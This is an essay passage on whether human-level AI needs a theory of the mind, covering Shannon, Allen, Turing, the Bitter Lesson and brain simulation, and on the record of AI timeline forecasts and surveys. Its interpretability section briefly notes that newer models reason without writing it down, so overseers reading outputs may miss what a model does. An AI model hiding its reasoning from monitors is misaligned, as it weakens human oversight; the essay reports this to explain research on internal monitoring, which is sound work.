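If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it concerns only when human-level AI could be built, since someone might find the theory one day. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has denied that the theory is far off. Turing, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton gave reasons to think that people could build human-level AI without such a theory.

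### Shannon's condition

Claude Shannon made the argument in 1961, in the discussion of John Pierce's lecture. He agreed with the optimists that a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation might be very slow, and someone would first have to describe the brain "exactly, and in all detail". Nobody could do that, because researchers knew neither the brain's full circuitry nor how its individual components worked.

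Better hardware would not have solved this problem. Shannon wrote in 1963 that even if engineers had ten billion circuit elements, his estimate of the number of neurons in the brain, "we would, by no means, know how to connect them up".

Shannon was right that a computer needs exact instructions, but the instructions don't have to describe a brain. His own wording allowed for a description of "the desired computing operation" instead. Someone who wants a program to sort shoes by size only has to describe the sorting, not what happens in a shopkeeper's head. The operation can also be a method of learning, in which case the programmer describes exactly how the machine should change in response to examples, but not the resulting skill. Every modern neural network meets Shannon's condition in this way.

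### The complexity brake

Fifty years later, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" in about 2045, after which machines would improve too fast for anyone to foresee the results. He relied heavily on the exponential growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves replied that this growth would only make existing software run faster. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, as reproduced on the website *Existential risk from AI*, says that creating the necessary software would take "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

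They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep expanding their theories. The computer scientist Peter Kassan had given examples in *Skeptic* magazine a few years earlier. In thirty years, the estimated number of neurons in the brain had grown from between three and ten billion to 100 billion. Scientists had also assumed that glial cells, which they thought outnumbered neurons nine to one, only held the brain together. This was reported in 2004 to be wrong.

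AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's argument into premises and finds three possible ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. So Allen considered building a mind without understanding the human one, but he said little against it. He thought AI research was far from success, was not improving exponentially, and suffered from a complexity brake of its own. AI Impacts objects that slow progress and a long way to go don't show that researchers will miss a particular date, unless someone can measure both the rate of progress and how much remains to be done.

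Allen's case soon looked weaker. In 2012, a year after his article, a neural network won the main annual photo-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the best rival. Much of the later progress in AI came from larger networks trained in broadly the same way.

Kurzweil's reply in the same magazine that month was mostly about the brain. Allen had written that evolution shaped every structure in it for a particular purpose. Kurzweil objected that the genome is too small to specify so much design. It has about three billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that about 50 million bytes would remain after compression, roughly half of them concerning the brain. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't list them individually.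 It must contain general instructions that apply many times, and experience has to supply the rest.

This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit has its own design, but a weaker one to the complexity brake, because a short recipe can still be very hard to work out. Scientists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003, apart from some gaps, but nobody can tell from the sequence how people understand a sentence. Kurzweil also seems to have shared Allen's view that understanding the brain was the main route to AI, but he thought this understanding was "a lot closer than most people think", as Matt Ridley put it in a column about Kurzweil's next book.

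### Evolution and flight

Evolution produced human minds without any theory of how they work, so such a theory can't be strictly necessary to build one. But evolution took billions of years and a vast number of animals. A doubter can accept that blind trial and error works and still say that no laboratory could repeat it on that scale.

Turing had suggested a less laborious kind of trial and error in 1950. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". This was meant to be quicker than writing the whole program by hand. He guessed that a program for his imitation game would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

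Turing expected to need several attempts to get the child machine right. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it, and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to heredity, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thought this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it, whereas natural mutations are random.

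Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, and he had managed to teach his own experimental child machine only a few things. But several years before the field of AI had a name, he saw that building a thinking machine would not require a full theory of how it worked. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

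Aircraft are another popular counterexample, because engineers built them without copying birds' flapping wings. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves used birds to make the opposite point. They wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, since one would also have to know how everything works together. They were right about simulating a bird, but an airline doesn't need to do that. A human-level AI likewise doesn't need to simulate a person, as long as it does the work about as well.

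The history of flight doesn't show that engineers can succeed without any understanding, though. The Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in their own wind tunnel and thought hard about how a pilot could control an aircraft. They could ignore much of how birds work because they had a good way to find out what makes a wing produce lift. AI researchers in 1970 had no comparable way to find out what would make a program understand a story.

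### Skills that nobody wrote down

Machine learning eventually gave them one, and language models are the clearest example. A language model consists of a huge set of adjustable numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word (or, in most models, piece of a word). The numbers start out random.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She took the shoes back because they were too small", and the model has received everything up to "too". An untrained model with a 50,000-word vocabulary will give "small" a probability of about 1 in 50,000. The training program scores the prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the word that came next. Here the score is about 10.8, and lower scores are better. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each of the model's numbers would have improved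 the score, and changes them all slightly in the better direction. It does this for a huge number of words, usually in large batches. A trained model might give "small" a probability of 30%, for a score of 1.2.

The model can predict "small" more easily if it detects that an adjective is likely to come next, that "they" refers to the shoes, and that people return shoes that don't fit. Programmers don't enter any of this or give the model a grammar or dictionary. But changes that capture such patterns improve the score, so training tends to keep them.

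Kassan, like Bar-Hillel in his toy box example, thought programmers would have to supply such knowledge. His example was a committee that denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence". He wrote that no program could work out who "they" are without a "knowledge base" about committees and people who want to march. Language models can now work this out without anyone writing a knowledge base for them.

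Kassan made the same mistake when he estimated the length of a program to simulate the brain. He assumed one line of code for each of the thousand trillion connections in the cortex, which made the program about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows. He concluded that the chance of finishing it was "effectively zero", and said it didn't matter whether the complexity was in the program or in the data. But the difference matters a great deal if a computer can produce the data by itself. The core of a program that trains a language model fits into a few hundred lines, though the trained model may contain hundreds of billions of numbers.

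Most people in AI once shared Kassan's assumption. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls interviewing Geoffrey Hinton when neural networks were still outside the mainstream. Wright assumed, as most researchers did, that a person would somehow have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. In a 2018 lecture, Hinton said that starting with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" works much better. The system gains a lot of linguistic knowledge through training, he added, but it "wasn't put in by people". Wright suspects that even Hinton had not fully foreseen this in 1983.

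Language models have gained some abilities that nobody was trying to produce. Wright cites the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, who gave models classic test questions about what other people believe. GPT-3, released in 2020, answered 40% correctly, and GPT-4 answered 95% correctly three years later. The models may have learned from similar questions in their training text, so the scores could exaggerate their ability to reason about other minds. But whatever ability they had came from training on text, and nobody had to give them a theory of how people reason about minds.

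Language models still depended on human thought. They learned from text that people had written, and companies then refined them by having people write sample answers or choose the better of two. People can often recognise a better answer without being able to say why it is better, so comparing answers also avoids the need for a stated rule. The researchers needed to understand a lot about learning, such as how to calculate billions of small adjustments efficiently, but they didn't need to know how a person understands a sentence.

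### The Bitter Lesson

Language models could be an exception, but Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that they fit a decades-old pattern. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. He describes how researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This always helped in the short term, and the researchers found it satisfying. Then progress slowed, and a more general method that used far more computation overtook their programs.

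| Field | What researchers built in | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive search |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search, and learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then neural networks |
| Vision | Ideas about edges, shapes and other features | Neural networks |

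Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If researchers have a fixed amount of computing power, adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer time than a typical project lasts, much more computing power becomes available, and search and learning benefit most from it. Time spent adding human knowledge is time not spent on those methods, and the added knowledge can make them harder to use.

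Sutton agrees with Allen that minds are extremely complicated, and calls their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Allen thought this complexity would hold back the software for a long time, but Sutton thinks researchers should stop trying to write it into programs and build only methods that can discover it.

Human knowledge contributed to some of the successes Sutton cites, so his examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. Chess masters helped to tune the way Deep Blue evaluated positions. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, began by learning from human games, although a successor did better without them. Sutton himself notes that vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. Still, the examples support the claim that nobody had to work out how people play Go or recognise faces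 before building machines that could do it.

*The Bitter Lesson* also helps to explain why the demand for a theory once seemed reasonable. Judging by the computers of 1970, adding human knowledge was the most practical way to improve a program. This was largely because computing was expensive, but those who demanded a theory mistook it for a fact about minds.

### Simulating a brain

The doubters have a much better record on the claim that no theory of the brain is close. Some of their opponents hoped to avoid the problem by copying a brain instead of explaining it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointed out that scanners let researchers model and simulate systems that nobody understands. According to AI Impacts' summary, Allen answered that researchers also need to know how the scanned parts behave to complete the model.

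Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports Allen's argument. The worm has just over 300 neurons with about 7,000 connections between them, and biologists published a nearly complete map of this nervous system in 1986. Some twenty years later, Kassan wrote that nobody had yet produced a computer model of it.

According to The Wire Science, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience in 2009 that within a decade his group would use a supercomputer to simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project for funding in 2013, with a planned budget of more than a billion euros over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year.

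The project continued under new leaders with less ambitious aims and ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain, computers with circuits modelled on neurons, and a shared online platform for brain research, but not the simulation of a whole human brain that Markram had predicted. His separate project in Switzerland had simulated about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2015, or about one for every 2.8 million in a human brain.

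Simulations of small animals have made more progress. In 2024 a team in Beijing published a model of 136 of the roundworm's neurons, connected to a simulated body that wriggled towards food. That year, an international group also published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple simulation of the whole brain. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions.

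The fly simulation is modest evidence for Cannon's view, since the wiring and some simple rules were enough to predict behaviour that nobody had programmed. But the simulation gave all neurons the same basic electrical properties and left out hormones and learning. A human brain also has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Allen's doubts about copying a brain still look right, though language models have advanced without anyone copying one.

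### Knowing what has been built

The doubters' best reply is that people who build a machine without understanding it can't be sure what they have built. It may do as well as a person on every test anyone thinks of and then fail at something else that nobody could have predicted.

Kassan raised this problem for neural networks. Testers can compare an ordinary program with a detailed specification and correct the faulty code, but a network has only a vague instruction to learn a pattern. Testers also can't try every input. An 8 × 8 grid of black or white squares has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 18 quintillion, and testing a million a second would take about 585,000 years. Kassan exaggerated the contrast, since nobody tests a word processor on every possible document, and developers can often correct a network with more training, though this can also change behaviour that nobody thought to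 check.

The Wire Science describes an image-recognition program that identified a set of black and yellow lines as a school bus with 99% confidence. The program had presumably learned from its training photographs that those colours were a reliable sign of a bus, so it could do well on ordinary photographs without using the wheels or windows. Similarly, few people would have guessed from Claude Fable 5's ability to program that it would solve only three of the 85 problems in the 2026 vision test.

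Managers hire shop assistants without understanding their brains, so trusting someone with a job can't require a full theory of how their mind works. But managers have a lifetime's experience of other people, so they can safely assume that an applicant who explains the returns policy well can also tell a left shoe from a right one. They have much less reason to assume that two abilities go together in a new kind of machine.

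Researchers in interpretability try to fill this gap by studying what happens inside trained models. The introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of Anthropic's interpretability work, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years, Anthropic's team aimed to explain models completely by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems.

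Both teams are still trying to understand models. Lindsey thinks interpretability has become more urgent, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, so people who read only what it writes may miss more of what it is doing. The team is working on ways to monitor the activity inside a model directly.

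Researchers' incomplete understanding of their own models suggests that Allen was partly right about the complexity brake. They can read every number in a language model, and they can stop it, change it and run it again as often as they like, which nobody can do with a living brain. If they still can't fully explain the model, understanding a mind may be harder than building one. That supports Allen's pessimism about brain science but undermines the assumption that understanding has to come first.

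Not understanding how a machine works is also a poor reason to predict that it will fail. Wright points out that language models' ability to write computer code was a surprise, and that developers improved it only after it appeared. People who don't understand a system will underestimate it as well as overestimate it. They should therefore be less certain about when human-level AI will arrive, and take both early and late dates more seriously.

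The argument from lack of understanding was sound for symbolic AI, in which someone has to state a rule before a machine can follow it, but it fails for abilities that machines learn. Doubters can still defend the narrower claim that understanding may be necessary to establish that a machine has reached human level. The alternative is to let the machine do the whole range of human work and see what goes wrong, as Nilsson's employment test would require. That may be acceptable in a shoe shop, where a mistake leads to a refund, but it is dangerous when the work includes running a power grid.

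## What collections of predictions and surveys show

Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor guide to what most AI researchers expected. Collections of published predictions give a broader picture, and surveys are better still because they include people who would never have published a prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied the best-known collection of AI predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

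### Turning predictions into dates

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If it gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. A few predictions were about machines slightly below human level or far above it. He left their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

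Armstrong had to guess which date some predictions meant. "Within twenty years", written in 1960, could mean 1980 or any time between 1960 and 1980, which would give a midpoint of 1970. He made all these decisions himself, though he and Sotala published the data and invited readers to come up with their own dates.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts were predicting badly. They were right about individuals, since if one person says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that the predictions may still be informative as a group. If customers guessed how many shoes a shop had in stock, nearly all of them could be far off while the middle guess was close, provided that about as many guessed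 too high as too low.

### When to trust an expert

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor predictions even before they looked at the dates, because of earlier research on which tasks experts do well. They summarised that research in a table, given here in slightly plainer words.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| The thing they are judging stays the same | It keeps changing |
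| They are judging objects | They are judging behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problems are fairly predictable | The problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task is repetitive | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective judgement |
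| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break it up |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Feedback is one of the most important of these conditions. A shop assistant who guesses customers' shoe sizes makes thousands of guesses and finds out within a minute whether each one was right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 25 years may have retired before finding out. The only condition that clearly favours AI forecasters is that people expect some errors.

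Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by splitting the question into parts, or by making shorter-term predictions that they can check. Some people in the collection did this, but a surprisingly large number didn't. Armstrong and Sotala cite Good's 1962 essay as an example of a prediction based only on feeling. That is a little unfair to Good, who argued from evolution and cost, but he had no way to test whether those arguments led to the right date.

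A forecaster also has to decide what sort of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of hard work and money, from "insight", which takes a new and unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but usually not extremely late. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a fairly steady rate for decades because the efforts of many engineers averaged out.

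Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would solve such a problem, even though they knew what they were trying to prove. In 2012 nobody could even say which insights human-level AI still needed, or whether it needed any. Many people had predicted that it would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. That prediction treats the whole problem as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that the people making it often didn't justify this assumption.

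### The mistake about experts

The study's most damaging finding was that experts' predictions looked like non-experts'. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). If knowing about AI made no difference to the dates people gave, there would be little reason to ask experts.

But Armstrong and Sotala had misread their own spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Several columns recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction, and one of these, headed "expert authority", apparently marked predictions that rested on an expert's intuition, either the predictor's own or somebody else's. It marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

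An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were each in both groups, because they had made several predictions and supported them in different ways. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was in the non-expert group. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whom Minsky accused of making up the quotation attributed to Minsky, was in the expert group.

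The finding that experts and laypeople make similar predictions therefore doesn't hold. It still appeared in a Google DeepMind paper in April 2025, nine years after the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
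| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers picked 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers. Perhaps they knew more about the problem, or perhaps optimists were more likely to choose to work on general intelligence. People outside all three named groups were the most doubtful. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and all the percentages would fit groups of just 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. In that case the 13% for "others" is one prediction out of eight. The table is reasonable evidence that AGI researchers were more optimistic than other people, but it can't show whether experts predict better than laypeople, because that would require comparing their dates with what happened.

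### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala describe a cynical explanation for this. Someone who predicts AI in about twenty years gets credit for working on something important, but nobody can prove them wrong until late in their career.

Predictions do cluster around that distance. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, and the mistake about experts doesn't affect these totals. If people had spread their dates evenly over the next century, only about 10% would have fallen in that range.

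Predictions may cluster at around twenty years for reasons other than cynicism. People who are unsure tend to give round numbers, and twenty years is a natural choice for something that seems neither close nor remote. Armstrong's method may also have added to the cluster, because it turned a vague range such as 10 to 30 years into exactly 20. AI Impacts found weak evidence that predictions cluster at around twenty years and little evidence that a bias causes the clustering.

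Armstrong and Sotala also noted how closely the 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the rest, and suggested that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed predictions had to be fairly short-range. A 1975 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 could not be on the list, even if it was wrong. A resemblance based on 15 cases is also weak evidence about whether the newer predictions would fail.

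The joke also implies that the predicted date keeps getting later, so that researchers in 2010 say 2030 and researchers in 2020 say 2040. Collections of single predictions test this poorly because different people made them at different times. Repeated surveys test it much better, and the AI Impacts surveys since 2016 don't show this pattern.

### Just in time for the predictor

Another cynical theory is that people predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it could still save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

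Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is about what chance would produce, since 20% would fall in that range if the predicted dates were spread evenly from 25 years before the expected death to 25 years after it.

Except for older predictors, the theory also conflicts with the joke that AI is always twenty years away. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects it at age 50, with decades still to live. Many predictors presumably expected to live to see human-level AI, but anyone who thinks it is close will expect that, whether or not they fear death.

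### Who gets into a collection

If sceptics have less reason to publish a date, as Muehlhauser suspected, a collection of predictions can badly misrepresent what researchers think. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 25 years and the other 80 expect to wait longer. If half of the optimists publish a date but only one in twenty of the others does, a collection will contain ten optimistic predictions and four cautious ones. Optimists will then make up 71% of the collection but only 20% of the researchers.

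Collectors also tend to find the predictions of people they already know about. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of 65 published forecasts came from only three groups. (The counts he lists are 5, 18, 23 and 29, which add up to 75, so the 29 is probably a misprint for 19.)

AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that the median date for human-level AI in public statements was less than a decade earlier than it would be in a survey of the same people. It expected that asking only already optimistic groups, such as AGI researchers, would make the median about twenty years earlier. Both numbers are guesses, but they imply that a list of failed predictions will exaggerate how many researchers expected human-level AI too early.

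### The first survey

In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence when computers would have the intelligence of a human adult. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives another version of the results. It lists Michie's figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The shares would then be 29%, 31% and 40%, which is close enough not to matter.

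These answers count against the usual story that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer was 50 years, longer than in almost every survey since. Michie offered only a few possible answers, so someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. Even so, his respondents seem no more optimistic than people who answered similar questions forty years later.

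Michie's question about dates was answered by 63 people, while the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Grace argues that if the two disagree, the eleven are more likely to be unusual than Michie's group is to be unusually cautious. She accepts that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the first years after the Dartmouth workshop, but most of them no longer were by 1972, five years after Simon's deadline for a chess champion.

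The answers were cautious, but not all of them were right. When Grace wrote in 2015, almost three-quarters could not yet have been proved wrong. The 50-year predictions came due in 2022, so well over half of the answers have now failed.

### The fiftieth anniversary poll

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the workshop. The audience included many prominent researchers, all the surviving members of the workshop, and some graduate students. They answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. One question, which echoed the 1955 proposal, was about the earliest that machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Two more were about the earliest that people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought by machine.

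| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough | People understand the brain's architecture well enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19% | 49% | 46% |
| Later than that | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |
| Number of answers | 123 | 89 | 110 |

This is the only one of these surveys that asked when people would understand human thought well enough to reproduce it. If a lack of understanding had been the main obstacle, people who expected the understanding by 2056 should have expected human-level AI soon afterwards. But far more people expected the understanding by then than expected the AI. Fewer people answered the question about the brain's basic operations, but that can't explain the gap. Even if all 34 missing people had given a later date or said never, 36% would still have expected the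 understanding within 50 years.

The audience may have expected a long delay between understanding thought and building a machine that could think, but the question's wording is a more likely explanation. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" could include humour, creativity and emotional insight, and a person might reasonably expect a machine to reason well long before it has all of those. The wording may also explain why 41% said never. In Müller and Bostrom's survey six or seven years later, only 4% said that the chance of a machine existing that could do most human jobs would never reach 50%.

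### From 2009 to 2013

The next surveys were small, and AGI enthusiasts answered most of them. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at an AGI conference. As a group, the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected 35 answers at another conference, where the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

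Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013 to get a wider range of opinion, and received 170 answers. They asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier target than HLMI.

| Group | Answered | 50% date (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
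| People at two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

AGI enthusiasts were the most likely to answer and supplied 42% of the replies, which pulled the overall median date towards theirs. But the groups' medians differed by only ten years. Even attendees of the philosophy conference, where Hubert Dreyfus had been a main speaker, gave a median of 2048. Selection may have had more effect within each group, since people who considered the question silly would have had little reason to answer, and 71 of the 100 most-cited authors didn't.

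Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most to such a machine, and let people choose several. Cognitive science, the study of how minds work, was the most common choice at 48%. Algorithms discovered by studying the brain got 42%, artificial neural networks 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Many experts still expected the study of human thought to be among the biggest contributors, while neural networks were starting to win photo-recognition contests. But they didn't treat it as a condition for success, and Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

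### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, because it has asked researchers nearly identical questions several times. Its team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences and journals. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on the risks would not be especially likely to answer. About 15% of those contacted took part, and the team paid them.

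In 2016 the respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. If respondents always expected human-level AI to be the same number of years away, the date would have moved six years later, but it moved one year earlier.

By autumn 2023 the 50% date had moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues also invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but they found no sign that this had much effect on the answers.

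Opinions about particular abilities changed much less. Respondents in both years also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, those estimates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move earlier. But the small shift also suggests that the big change was in how researchers thought the separate abilities would combine.

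AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expectations have probably moved earlier again. They may still be too late, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts' forecasts have lagged behind events over the past 18 months.

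*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This view is about policy and doesn't give a date for human-level AI, but it would be an odd one for people who expected little further progress.

In the table, the wait runs from the year of the survey to the median or 50% date.

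| Survey | Answers | What people were asked to date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 63 | Intelligence at adult human level | About 50 years |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 31 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 39 years |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | About 27 years |
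| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 45 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 38 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 24 years |

The median predicted wait grew from about 27 years in 2012–13 to 45 in 2016. The 2016 survey's target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), was much harder than the one Müller and Bostrom used, so the increase doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

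### Why the wording matters so much

Small changes in a survey question's wording can move the predicted date of human-level AI by decades. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year when the probability would reach a given level, such as 50%. It asked the other half for the probability within a given number of years. It assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so a large difference between the versions must come from the wording, not from who answered.

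Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked again at the individual answers from 2023. One question was about when machines could do a retail salesperson's whole job better and more cheaply than a person. People asked for the chance of this by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. The two groups' answers implied different timelines, although the groups were made up of similar people.

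The same thing happened with the questions about all human work.

| Question in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every task? | In 20 years |
| What is the chance of this within 20 years? | 30% |
| What is the chance of this within 40 years? | 50% |
| When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation? | In 70 years |
| What is the chance of this within 50 years? | 10% |

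Nobody knows which version of the question gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The answers probably differ because most researchers don't have a date in mind until someone asks for one. They then have to make one up, and may take a hint from the numbers in the question. Someone who sees the options 10, 20 and 40 years may suppose that a sensible answer lies in that range.

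The gap between tasks and occupations is stranger, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Before answering the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then suggest a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they hadn't considered when asked about tasks. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people imagined physical work only when they thought about occupations, or took that question to be about when employers would use the machines, despite instructions to the contrary.

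The final date also depends on how researchers combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate that person's probability for every future year, then averaged the probabilities across people. One confident person can have a large effect on this average. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 5% and 60%, the average is 22% but the median is only 5%. Adamczewski used the median instead and combined the questions about tasks and occupations, which moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. He is not at all sure that the median is the better choice, but is much more confident that people should stop reporting a single year.

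A single year also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Most didn't seem to realise this, as only 10% said their views on when HLMI would exist differed "a lot" from a typical AI researcher's.

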